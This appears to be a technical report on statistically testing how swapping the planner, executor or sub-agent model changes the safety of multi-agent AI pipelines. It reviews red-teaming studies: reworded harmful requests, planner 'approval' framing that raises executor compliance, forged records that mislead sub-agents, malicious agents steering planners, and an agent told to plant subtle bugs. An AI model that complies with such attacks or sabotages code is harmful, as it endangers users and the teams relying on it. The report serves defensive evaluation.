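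If a swap only has to avoid making the pipeline less safe, the tester does not need to test for a decrease in the rate of unsafe runs. Small margins still require many runs. If the true rate is 12% in both configurations, ruling out a two-point rise with 80% power takes about 3,260 independent runs per configuration, while ruling out a five-point rise takes about 520.

### Many comparisons

If all nine single swaps were harmless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each swap's p-value has to be below 0.05/9 = 0.0056.

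The Holm procedure gives the same protection and never flags fewer swaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is looser and is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the swaps it flags, on average. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/9, then flags the swaps with the k smallest p-values.

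Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030, and the other five are above 0.2. All four are significant without a correction. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the tester made, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects across all pairs for this reason. In a small study, the correction can leave no significant results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ten pairs of multi-agent configurations on about 100 forecasting questions. Resampling the data gave 95% intervals that excluded zero for three pairs, but no pair reached significance after a Bonferroni correction.

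When a team tests for harm, correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. A strict correction is therefore a poor choice for a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to some extra runs. The correction should be applied when the team claims that a swap is safe. If a team tries nine models that are each exactly at the limit and ships whichever one passes, it has up to a 37% chance of approving at least one of them by luck.

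### Stopping early

A tester who checks the data after each batch and stops at the first significant result is also making many comparisons. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

The remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use stricter thresholds for the early ones. With one check halfway and one at the end, a common rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. This barely reduces statistical power, and testing can stop after half the runs when B is obviously dangerous.

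A team can abandon B at any point if it is willing to reject a good model occasionally, but approving B early needs the stricter threshold. Each check should also wait until every configuration has finished the same scenarios, because the runs that finish first are often the short, easy ones.

### A plan with a budget

Here is a plan for the three-role office pipeline with four candidate models. It assumes the variances from the invented 40-scenario data and costs of $20 to write and check each scenario and $1 per run.

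| Stage | Scenarios | Configurations and runs per scenario | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model reruns | 100 | Reference, 3 runs | 300 |
| Screening | 300, including the first 100 | Reference, 3 runs; nine single swaps, 1 run each | 3,600 |
| Factorial | 350 new | 6 configurations, 2 runs each | 4,200 |

The reruns come first because they take few resources and can show that the rest of the plan won't work. If the reference never fails, the scenarios are too easy. If its results vary more than expected, the later stages need more repeats.

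In the screening round, the team runs the reference again, interleaved with the swaps. Each estimated swap effect has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the team follows up any rise of more than three points, it has an 81% chance of catching a true five-point rise. It also has about a 9% chance of following up a harmless swap, or roughly one false lead for every nine harmless swaps. The screening also gives a first estimate of v_between, which the team can use to resize the last stage.

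Suppose the screening flags B as planner, and B and C as executors. The factorial then combines planners A and B with executors A, B and C and keeps A as the checker, for 2 × 3 = 6 configurations. It uses new scenarios because some of the flagged swaps had bad luck on the old ones. With 350 scenarios and two runs of each, a comparison has about an 80% chance of showing that a harmless swap stays within a five-point margin.

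The same design would need about 2,150 scenarios for a two-point margin. That figure may be too high, because it assumes a harmless swap changes individual scenarios as much as the harmful one did. If the swap changed none of them, about 770 scenarios would be enough.

The plan uses 8,100 runs and 650 scenarios and costs $21,100. A full factorial on the 300 screening scenarios would take 19,200 runs, even with one run per scenario for each combination. Harmless control tasks would add to the cost of either design. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the average list price of a run ranged from $0.45 to $10.67, depending on the agent and model. At those prices, the plan's 8,100 runs would cost between about $3,600 and $86,000.

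The main weakness of this plan is that the screening tests each model only alongside A. A checker that works well with A's plans but misses the mistakes in B's would pass the screening, and the factorial wouldn't test it. A team that expects to change several models at once should add that exact combination to the screening, which takes another 300 runs.

### What a handful of models can stand for

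*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, advises evaluators to state whether a score covers only a benchmark's own questions or similar ones too. The same distinction applies to the models in a swap test. The plan could show that B is a worse executor than A in this pipeline, but it samples only four models, which is little evidence for a general claim such as "cheaper models make worse executors".

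More runs of the same four candidates don't show whether other models would be safe. If 53% of the models on the market were unsafe as executors, a random sample of four would still all be safe about one time in twenty. In practice, teams choose candidates because they are popular or affordable, and several may come from the same developer and share much of their training, so the four may provide less information than four independent models would. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend that an evaluation name the pairing of agent and model it tested. For a swap test, that means naming the model in every role, including the roles where the model never changed.

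## What have swaps of the planner or the executor shown?

Few researchers have replaced the model in just one role, and most who did were mainly studying something else. In one experiment, a new planner nearly doubled the rate of harmful compliance. In another, replacing the main agent changed almost nothing, while replacing the sub-agent increased wrong answers from 4 in 180 to 98. A likely explanation is that safety depends most on the model that reads the evidence of danger, which is the planner in some pipelines and the executor in others.

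### Five routes to the executor

Liu and colleagues set out to explain why a pipeline can be more or less safe than its executor working alone. They sent their 30 harmful scenarios, worded plainly or as routine work, to the executor by five routes:

1. The executor gets the plain request directly.
2. The executor gets the reworded request directly.
3. The planner responds to the reworded request, and the executor gets its output as an ordinary user message.
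4. The planner responds to the plain request, and the executor's prompt says that the planner has approved the task.
5. The planner responds to the reworded request, and the executor gets the same approval message.

Each percentage in this table is the share of 90 runs, three per scenario, in which the main judge labelled the executor's output as compliance.

| Route | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
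|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planner used* | *Claude Haiku 4.5* | *Claude Haiku 4.5* | *Claude Haiku 4.5* | *GPT-4o-mini* |
| 1. Plain, direct | 43.3% | 8.9% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| 2. Reworded, direct | 64.4% | 23.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| 3. Reworded, planner's output | 41.1% | 27.8% | 41.1% | 25.6% |
| 4. Plain, planner and approval | 31.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| 5. Reworded, planner and approval | 43.3% | 38.9% | 56.7% | 8.9% |

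Subtracting one route's result from another's gives three differences, which add up to the total change from a plain direct request to a reworded request in the full pipeline. All figures are in percentage points.

| Contrast | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (route 2 − route 1) | +21.1 | +14.4 | +14.4 | +7.8 |
| Planner behaviour (route 3 − route 2) | −23.3 | +4.4 | −8.9 | 0.0 |
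| Approval framing (route 5 − route 3) | +2.2 | +11.1 | +15.6 | −16.7 |
| Total | 0.0 | +30.0 | +21.1 | −8.9 |

Rewording the requests made GPT-4o-mini much more compliant, but adding the Claude planner cancelled the increase. GPT-4o-mini therefore complied with 43.3% of requests both in the original wording without the planner and in the reworded version with it. A tester who measured only those two conditions would conclude that the pipeline made no difference. With Gemini there was no such cancellation, and compliance rose from 8.9% to 38.9%.

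The table also contains some executor swaps, because three of the executors shared a planner. On reworded requests in the full pipeline, replacing GPT with DeepSeek raised compliance by 13 points, and replacing GPT with Gemini lowered compliance by 4. Liu and colleagues separately tested the larger GPT-4o with the same planner, and its compliance was 4 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's.

Changing one sentence of the executor's prompt had a much larger effect than any of these swaps. When the prompt told executors to evaluate the task independently, instead of saying that the planner had approved it, GPT's compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% and DeepSeek's from 60.0% to 23.3%. (GPT's 60.0% starting point is itself 17 points above its result in the main table for the same kind of pipeline, so these rates are noisy.)

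### Replacing the planner

Liu and colleagues tested four pipelines that each used a single model as both planner and executor. These pipelines alone can't separate the planner's effect from the executor's, but comparing each one with the pipeline from the main experiment that had the same executor shows the effect of changing only the planner.

Swapping the planner had the largest effect when Gemini was the executor. Compliance in the full pipeline was 38.9% with the Claude planner and 75.6% with a Gemini planner, a difference of about 37 points.

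These two figures come from separate experiments, so something besides the planner could have changed. The direct routes provide a check because they involve no planner and should give the same results both times. The reported contrasts imply that Gemini complied with about 10% of plain direct requests in the second experiment, compared with 8.9% in the first, and with 23% of reworded ones in both. A large gap appeared only when a planner was involved. On reworded requests without the approval message, compliance was 28% with the Claude planner and about 58% with the Gemini planner.

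The same comparison is possible for the other executors. This table shows the total change in compliance from a plain direct request to a reworded request in the full pipeline.

| Executor | With the Claude planner | With a different planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 points | +17.2 points (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.0 points | +65.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +21.1 points | +41.1 points (DeepSeek-Chat) |
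| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.9 points | −8.9 points (GPT-4o-mini) |

The Claude planner gave the safer result every time, although the five-point difference in the last row could easily be chance. In the first three rows, the other planner was the same model as the executor. Models may be more likely to follow plans written by a copy of themselves, in which case the choice of Claude as planner explains less of the difference. Testing a GPT planner with a Gemini executor would help to check this, but Liu and colleagues did not run that pair or the other remaining mixed pairs.

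### How much do refusals explain?

As the planner, Claude refused 46.7% of plain requests, while GPT-4o-mini refused 13.5%. On reworded requests, these rates fell to 8.9% and 1.1%.

Liu and colleagues examined the effect of refusals on plain requests that went through the Claude planner to the GPT executor. GPT complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when it had written steps. They conclude that the planner protects the system by refusing. They also conclude that its steps can make a task more dangerous, because GPT complied less often, in 64.4% of cases, when it received the reworded requests directly.

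The first conclusion is plausible, but this comparison can't establish the second. The planner decided which requests went into each group, and it presumably refused the most obviously harmful ones. Suppose it refused the 15 most blatant of 30 requests and passed on the other 15 unchanged. If the executor alone would accept 10% of the blatant requests and 80% of the subtler ones, it would comply with 45% of all 30, but with 80% of those the planner passed on. The planner would seem to have made the requests more dangerous, although it had only filtered them.

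The groups were also small. The percentages match 1 compliance in the 16 scenarios where the planner refused and 11 in the 14 where it wrote a plan. Eleven out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 92%, which includes 64.4%. A controlled version would give the executor the same 14 requests with and without the planner's steps, or have the planner write steps for all 30 scenarios.

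Refusals also can't explain most of the cancellation in GPT's results. GPT's compliance fell by 23 points on reworded requests, but the Claude planner refused only 8.9% of those. Even if GPT would otherwise have complied with all the requests the planner refused, the refusals would account for only about nine points of the drop. The rest could be due to chance, or the planner's steps may have made GPT more cautious or less likely to carry out the task in a way the judge counted.

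Gemini's results are better evidence that a pipeline can make an executor more compliant. Gemini complied with 8 of 90 plain requests when it got them directly and 34 of 90 when they went through the Claude planner with the approval message. This comparison includes every scenario, so the planner's choice of what to refuse can't explain the increase. The planner refused nearly half of these requests, so if Gemini rarely complied after a refusal, it complied with about 70% of the rest. Gemini received the planner's steps and the approval message together, so either could have caused the increase.

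### How firm are these results?

None of the 12 contrasts (three for each of four executors) was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's total rise of 30 points did remain significant, as did the 34-point rise when a Gemini planner was placed between the reworded request and the Gemini executor. Liu and colleagues didn't directly test the 37-point difference between the Claude and Gemini planners, but their p-values imply standard errors of about 5 to 10 points for contrasts of this kind, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

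The Claude executor's figures are harder to compare with the others' because it had a GPT planner and they had a Claude one. Its compliance in the full pipeline was much lower than the GPT executor's (8.9% against 43.3%), but the planner may explain some of that difference.

The clearest result comes from the larger run of 114 scenarios, which repeated the original 30. Rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, but barely changed it for Claude. The three increases remained significant after correction (p ≤ 0.00005), and counting ambiguous replies as compliance made little difference. A team choosing between these executors could therefore expect Claude to be less sensitive to harmless-sounding language, at least on requests like these. The totals for the full pipeline were much less stable on the added scenarios.

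The rerun also shows how noisy the smaller experiment was. On the original 30 scenarios, the effect of rewording was 30 points instead of 21 for GPT, and 24 instead of 14 for Gemini.

The executors had no working tools and could write at most 400 tokens, so all these figures measure willingness to comply. The judge that labelled the responses was harsher than the alternatives. The models were also mostly small, cheap and no longer current. The results are useful for showing how a planner can change an executor's behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how a current planner would perform.

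### Single swaps in PEAR

Dong and colleagues used working simulated tools and checked the outcomes with code. Their benchmark, PEAR, includes 120 attacks in which the user directly asks for something harmful, such as sending money to an attacker's account or revealing private travel bookings. The attacks are split evenly among harmful actions, privacy leaks and exhaustion of the system's resources. The researchers ran each attack five times.

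The tests covered three pairs of models from the GPT family and three from the Gemini family. In each family, two swaps between pairs change only the planner or only the executor, and these are shown here with the attack success rate before and after the swap.

| Swap | Other role | Harmful actions | Privacy leaks | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor: GPT-5-mini → GPT-5-nano | GPT-5 as planner | 81.0% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
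| Planner: GPT-5 → GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano as executor | 82.5% → 85.0% | 77.5% → 75.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Executor: Gemini 2.5 Pro → Flash | Pro as planner | 87.0% → 93.0% | 69.0% → 80.5% | 91.5% → 84.5% |
| Planner: Gemini 2.5 Pro → Flash | Flash as executor | 93.0% → 83.5% | 80.5% → 73.5% | 84.5% → 73.0% |

The GPT swaps made no difference that stands out from run-to-run variation. With Gemini, replacing Pro with the smaller Flash as executor raised the rate of harmful actions by 6 percentage points, and then replacing the planner as well lowered it by 9.5. Privacy leaks also became more common after the first swap and less common after the second. A tester who replaced both models at once would see only the net fall in harmful actions, from 87.0% to 83.5%.

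If the reported margins are standard errors, only three of the 12 differences are at least two standard errors from zero. One of these, the fall in resource exhaustion when Flash replaced Pro as planner, is the only difference that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. That fall may simply reflect Flash's speed, because timeouts count as successful attacks. The margins come from repeating the same 40 attacks of each type, so they don't include uncertainty about how results would differ on new attacks.

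The remaining Gemini differences could reflect how well each pipeline completed tasks in general. In a related experiment that allowed more rounds of planning, a Pro planner with a Pro executor completed 55% of ordinary tasks, a Pro planner with a Flash executor completed 68%, and a Flash planner with a Flash executor completed 60%. The pair that completed the most ordinary tasks also carried out harmful actions and leaked private data most often. Dong and colleagues see the same pattern within both families, although three pairs per family is weak evidence for a general rule.

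None of these pairs was safe, since the lowest attack success rate in the table is 69%. A team would need additional protection whichever pair it chose.

### Sub-agent swaps in coding products

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* provides cleaner swaps with newer models. It planted forged records in a file store and asked a main agent questions about fictional facts recorded there. The main agent had to send a sub-agent to read the files, much as a planner relies on an executor. Each forgery had the same two signs of being fake: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. A run counted as a failure if the system gave the forged answer to a question it had answered correctly without the forgery.

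In both products, the researchers kept the main agent the same and ran the sub-agent on either the main agent's model or a weaker one. The table gives failures out of 180 facts.

| Product and main agent | Forgery | Same model as sub-agent | Weaker model as sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | Note signed by an archivist | 0 | 20 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | Five documents supporting the false answer | 0 | 75 (Haiku 4.5) |
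| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | Note signed by an archivist | 1 | 44 (GPT-5.6-Terra) |

The swaps had effects of 11, 42 and 24 percentage points, far above the rate with a same-model sub-agent. When the store contained no forgery, delegating the reading to a weaker model caused no failures in either product.

The researchers also wrote their own small scaffold to try more combinations. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the main agent, there were 4 failures when the sub-agent was also Opus 4.6, 98 when it was GPT-4o-mini, and 148 when it was the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the main agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the sub-agent changed the number of failures from 98 to 97.

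This is the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result, where replacing the planner had the larger effect. Their planner read the original request, and the executor received only what the planner passed on. Here the sub-agent read the forged file, and the main agent received only a report. In both cases, the larger effect came from replacing the model that had direct access to the evidence.

An experiment with a simulated chain of agents supports this explanation. An attacker misled a worker, which then reported to one of five models. The models gave the wrong answer 94.7% to 98.0% of the time, so swapping one for another barely helped. When they also received the original record, the five models gave no wrong answers in 780 trials.

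In Claude Code, evidence can get lost when Haiku reports to Opus 5. When Opus read the five-document forgery itself, it mentioned the missing reference line in all 180 runs and accepted the false answer once. Haiku's reports included that warning in only 96 runs. Opus still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96, so Haiku's omissions don't explain all the failures. Comparing reports with and without the warning has the same weakness as the refusal analysis, because the warning wasn't randomly assigned to reports. With the archivist's note, reports containing the warning didn't lead to significantly fewer failures.

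These results may not fully apply to ordinary use. The researchers made the main agents delegate, but in ordinary use a main agent might open the file itself. They also designed the forgeries so that a careful reader could catch them. Even so, GPT-5.6-Sol reading alone accepted a different forgery, a false correction notice, on 172 of 180 facts, so a weaker sub-agent could add few errors. Repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time, which matters more for the 11-point effect than for the 42-point one.

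### Does a model that is safer alone stay safer in the pipeline?

Liu and colleagues found a possible exception to the rule that the model that is safer alone should also be the safer executor. DeepSeek complied with fewer plain direct requests than GPT (35.6% against 43.3%), but when each was the executor in a full pipeline with Claude as the planner, DeepSeek complied with more of the reworded requests (56.7% against 43.3%). Given the study's standard errors, either gap could be due to chance, so this reversal is only suggestive.

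On plain requests, Gemini was 34 points safer than GPT when both models got the requests directly, but 7 points less safe when the same requests went through the Claude planner with the approval message. The 7-point difference could be due to chance, but the loss of the 34-point advantage probably isn't.

In the forged-record swaps, by contrast, the rule held every time. Opus 5 caught more forgeries than Haiku when each read the files alone, and it was also the safer sub-agent. The pattern was the same for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra.

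The difference probably comes from how closely the standalone test resembled the job. A sub-agent reads files and looks for an answer, which is roughly what those models did when tested alone. Liu and colleagues' executors got plain requests when tested alone but pre-approved steps in the pipeline. An easy way to get more useful standalone scores would be to save the planner's messages from real runs and send them to each candidate executor, with the executor's normal prompt.

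Even when standalone rates are a good guide, they may not show which scenarios will fail. Only five of Claude Code's 20 failures with the archivist's note were among the 22 facts on which Haiku alone had accepted the note, so fixing those 22 cases would have left most of the system's failures in place.

A model's safety when tested alone is a poor guarantee that a pipeline using it will be safe. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports that web pages containing attacks made systems built on GPT-4o run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework. Such attacks could work even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection.

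### Are stronger models safer?

The forged-record tests suggest giving the reading job to the strongest model available, but *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) found that another kind of attack succeeded more often when more capable models did the reading. In the systems tested, worker models examined a request and reported to a manager model, which decided whether to act. The attacker hid a harmful request inside a story full of specialist detail. Across 42,000 trials with 12 managers and seven worker configurations, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable.

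They attribute this mainly to confidence. Stronger workers' reports were more likely to endorse the story firmly as legitimate, and the firm endorsement led managers to go ahead. In a statistical analysis of 14 workers, the certainty of their language accounted for 74% of the effect. That estimate could be wrong if stronger workers' reports were also more persuasive for another reason, such as more detail. A more direct test would be to edit the same reports to sound less certain and send both versions to the managers.

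The two findings may be compatible because resisting each attack takes different skills. A careful reader can catch a forged record if it has a date that doesn't fit. A plausible technical story may contain no such mistake, and a model that knows the subject well may be more likely to believe it. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both attacks on the same workers.

Some evidence favours stronger models in the main role. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave a main agent four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. In all eight comparisons between a frontier model and a cheaper one from the same developer, the frontier model had the lower harm score. In the OpenCode scaffold, for example, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.6.

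These swaps don't isolate the main agent's effect, because the choice of main agent also determines the sub-agents. On some tasks, all four sub-agents are copies of the main agent, so replacing it replaces the whole team. On others, they are copies of the developer's other model. Across the whole benchmark, the frontier and cheaper models work with the same kinds of team, but on different tasks.

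Which model looks safer as the main agent also depends on the outcome measured. In OpenCode, Kimi-K3 caused less final damage than GPT-5.6-Sol, with a harm score of 12.6 against 20.5. But when another sub-agent had contradicted the risky one, Kimi-K3 still acted on the risky advice 92.0% of the time, compared with 48.6% for Sol.

Changing the planner sometimes affects only the size of a problem. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six planner models by giving them misleading descriptions of what each worker could do. One description, meant to make planners split tasks into too many pieces, worked on all six, with the largest effect on GPT-5 and the smallest on Kimi-K2.5. Another made every planner almost stop using its web-search worker. These comparisons measured changes in the plans, so they don't show which planner would cause the least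 harm.

### When every role changes together

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models against instructions hidden in the planner's input. It concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, because GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate at 68%. But each model served as planner, executor and critic at once, and an attack counted as successful only if the critic reported that the plan had gone wrong. A model that was better at noticing attacks would therefore seem more vulnerable to them.

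A separate measure of how much the attacks changed the plans doesn't depend on the critic. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.52 to 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.45 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, even though the attack success rates for those two models were close to zero. GPT-5 may simply have been the more honest critic. Using the same critic for all nine planners would have avoided this problem.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also ran whole systems on one model at a time, with a malicious agent in each system trying to influence the planner. In the Magentic-One system, attacks succeeded 65% of the time with GPT-5.6-Sol and 52% with GPT-5.6-Terra. GPT-5.6-Sol, the stronger model, also completed more ordinary tasks (91% against 79%), so part of the difference may come from its greater ability to carry out instructions of any kind.

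Using a larger model can similarly improve a pipeline's normal performance while increasing the damage from sabotage. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, told the engineer agent in a software pipeline to insert subtle bugs, then measured how many of 164 programming problems the pipeline still solved. With the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, the pipeline solved 23% of the problems without sabotage, and sabotage made no difference. With the 27-billion-parameter version, sabotage cut the success rate from 98% to 44%.

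When the pipeline also had a reviewer and a fixer, the large model's success rate under sabotage recovered to 97%. The larger model was better at planting bugs, but also better at finding and repairing them. Since every role used the same model, the experiment doesn't show whether a small fixer could repair the bugs that a large saboteur plants. A team planning to save money with a smaller fixer would need to test that combination.

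## What can swaps reveal about how component models affect each other?

A pipeline can stay safe after a swap in either role and still become dangerous after a swap in both. For a pipeline in which model B can replace model A as planner, as executor, or as both, the interaction is

Y(B, B) − Y(B, A) − Y(A, B) + Y(A, A)

The interaction between planner and executor is the effect of swapping the executor under planner B minus the effect of the same swap under planner A. If the interaction is zero, swapping the executor has the same effect under either planner.

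Suppose the office pipeline is unsafe in 5% of runs with A in both roles, and in 6% when B replaces either the planner or the executor alone. If the two one-point effects add, the rate for (B, B) should be 7%. If the actual rate is 25%, the interaction is 25 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 18 points.

This could happen if the pipeline has two overlapping safeguards. Planner A always includes a step to check that the ticket exists, and executor A makes that check even when the plan leaves it out. Planner B leaves the step out, and executor B does only what the plan says. A pipeline with A in either role checks the ticket, but a pipeline with B in both roles never does.

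More runs of the single swaps would only confirm that each adds one point. They wouldn't reveal the danger, because executor B never receives a plan from planner B in either swap.

### Percentage points or odds?

The size of an interaction, and even its sign, can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the unsafe rate is 10% in the reference configuration, 20% after the planner swap, 30% after the executor swap and 45% after both. In percentage points, the interaction is 45 − 20 − 30 + 10 = +5, so the two swaps together raise the unsafe rate by 5 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

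Statisticians often compare rates like these using odds, the unsafe share divided by the safe share. The planner swap multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the executor swap by 3.86. If the two effects multiplied, the unsafe rate with both swaps would be 49%. The actual rate is 45%, so the interaction is negative on the log-odds scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding. Simonsohn made a similar point on the research-methods blog Data Colada in 2017, writing that the sign of an interaction in a log-odds model need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome.

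Percentage points are usually better for a release decision because they measure the extra unsafe runs. Log-odds can be better for comparing pipelines with very different starting rates, since a pipeline at 2% has little room to improve. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results. In the first example the choice hardly matters, because the log-odds prediction for (B, B) is also about 7%, far below 25%.

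If executor B is safer than A under one planner and less safe under the other, the planner and executor interact regardless of the scale used to compare the rates, because the effect of the swap reverses direction.

### How many runs does an interaction need?

Suppose the outcome of a single run has variance σ² and the tester can do N independent runs in total. To test one swap, the tester does N/2 runs in each of two configurations, so the estimated effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Measuring the interaction between two swaps requires four configurations, with N/4 runs in each, and the estimate combines the noise from all four. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

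Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so estimating an interaction as large as a single swap effect takes about four times as many runs as estimating the swap effect. If the interaction is half that size, the standard error must be halved again, which takes about 16 times as many runs in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives this derivation for experiments on people.

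Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% took about 1,360 independent runs in total. By these rules, detecting a five-point interaction would take about 5,400 runs, and a 2.5-point interaction about 21,800. A team that has already run all four configurations is in a slightly better position. Each single-swap effect uses only half of those runs, so the interaction's standard error is only about 1.4 times that of a single-swap effect.

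Looking for small interactions in a test designed for single swaps is a bad idea. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When an interaction does reach significance in such a study, its estimated size is, on average, more than three times the true size.

But the factor of 16 applies only when the interaction is smaller than the swap effects, which isn't the case for overlapping safeguards. Detecting the 18-point interaction would take only about 340 independent runs, while confirming either one-point swap effect would take more than 8,000 runs per configuration. A small test of (B, B) is therefore worthwhile even for a team that can't do enough runs to measure subtle interactions.

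### The missing fourth configuration

Calculating an interaction takes all four configurations, and published attack tests usually lack at least one. In PEAR, for example, Dong and colleagues didn't report attacks on a Gemini Flash planner with a Pro executor. Taking Pro as model A and Flash as model B, and writing x for the missing rate of harmful actions, the interaction is

83.5 − x − 93.0 + 87.0 = 77.5 − x

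The interaction is therefore zero if the missing rate is 77.5%, about −10 points if it is 87%, and about +8 points if it is 70%. All three are plausible. The GPT results have the same gap, because they don't include a test with GPT-5-mini in both roles.

For ordinary tasks, Dong and colleagues did publish complete sets of four results. This table shows the share of tasks completed when a second model replaces the first in one or both roles, and the interaction calculated from those shares.

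| First model → second | First in both roles | Second as executor | Second as planner | Second in both roles | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% | +19 points |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% | +7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 → V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% | +2 points |

Using the older Gemini model lowered task completion by 24 points when it was the executor and 31 points when it was the planner. If those losses simply added up, the pipeline would complete about 10% of tasks with the older model in both roles, but it completed 30%. A likely reason is that the weak planner had already ruined many of the tasks that a weak executor would have failed. If the published margins are standard errors, the Gemini interaction is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the other two interactions could easily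 be chance.

These results show that adding the effects of single swaps can give a badly wrong estimate of a fourth configuration. They measure task success, so they don't fill the gap in the attack data.

### A tentative interaction between GPT and Claude

Liu and colleagues tested all four combinations of GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner and executor, but in two separate experiments. The table shows how much compliance changed, in percentage points, from a plain direct request to a reworded request in the full pipeline.

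| | GPT executor | Claude executor |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT planner** | +17.2 | −8.9 |
| **Claude planner** | 0.0 | −13.9 |

With Claude as model A and GPT as model B, the interaction is 17.2 + 8.9 − 0.0 − 13.9, or about 12 points. This figure combines totals that Liu and colleagues published, but they didn't calculate it themselves. Each total is the pipeline's compliance minus the executor's compliance with direct requests. The planner isn't involved in direct requests, so the subtracted rates should cancel out, leaving the interaction in the pipeline's compliance.

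A positive number here means that the same-model pairs, taken together, were less safe than the mixed pairs. That would fit the idea that models trust plans written by a copy of themselves.

The estimate is too noisy to support that conclusion. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 7 to 9 points for three of the totals. If the fourth has a similar standard error and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 16 points and a 95% interval from roughly −20 to +44. Detecting a true 12-point interaction with this design would take about 400 scenarios instead of 30.

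Both same-model pairs also came from one experiment and both mixed pairs from the other, which creates a bias that more scenarios wouldn't remove. If something unrelated to the planner raised both totals in the same-model experiment by six points, it would produce the whole 12-point interaction.

The effect of rewording direct requests should show no interaction, so it can serve as a check. The same calculation for this effect gives 18.3 − 7.8 − 21.1 + 3.3, or about −7 points. Measuring each pipeline against reworded direct requests instead of plain ones removes this error, but it raises the estimated interaction from 12 points to about 19.

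The most interesting lead is the message saying that the planner had approved the task, which raised the GPT executor's compliance by 23 points when the planner was GPT and by 2 when it was Claude. With the Claude executor, the message lowered compliance by 17 points under the GPT planner and by 6 under the Claude planner. The interaction is about 32 points, with a standard error of about 12. This is harder to dismiss as chance, but it is the largest of several possible comparisons, and the figures again come from separate experiments. A good follow-up would interleave all four planner-executor pairs on the same new scenarios.

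### Replaying the planner's messages

A tester can learn more about how one model affects another by saving the messages between them. In message replay, the tester runs planners A and B on each scenario, saves their plans, and gives every saved plan to both executors. Each executor run begins from the scenario's starting state.

Both executors then receive identical plans, so chance differences in the planner's wording no longer affect the comparison. The tester should save several plans per scenario, because a single careless plan could make both executors look dangerous.

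If the planner writes one plan and then stops, it affects the rest of the pipeline only through that plan, so replaying the plan should give the same unsafe rates as live runs. In many pipelines, the executor can also report back and the planner can revise its instructions. Replay can then separate the effect of the first plan from the effect of the later exchange.

Suppose the unsafe rate is 12% with planner A and 20% with planner B, both with executor A. The tester adds a third set of runs that start from planner B's saved plan but use planner A for every later message. If 18% of these runs end unsafely, the first plan accounts for six points of the eight-point difference and the later exchange for two. A fourth set starts from A's plan and uses B for every later message. If its unsafe rate is 13%, B's later messages add only one point after A's plan, compared with two after B's own. When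 the two estimates differ widely, the first plan and the later exchange interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used saved conversations in a similar way in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. Nine models each wrote the early turns of 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and then all nine wrote final replies to every model's saved turns. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher when it finished Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations than when it finished its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano's turns than after its own.

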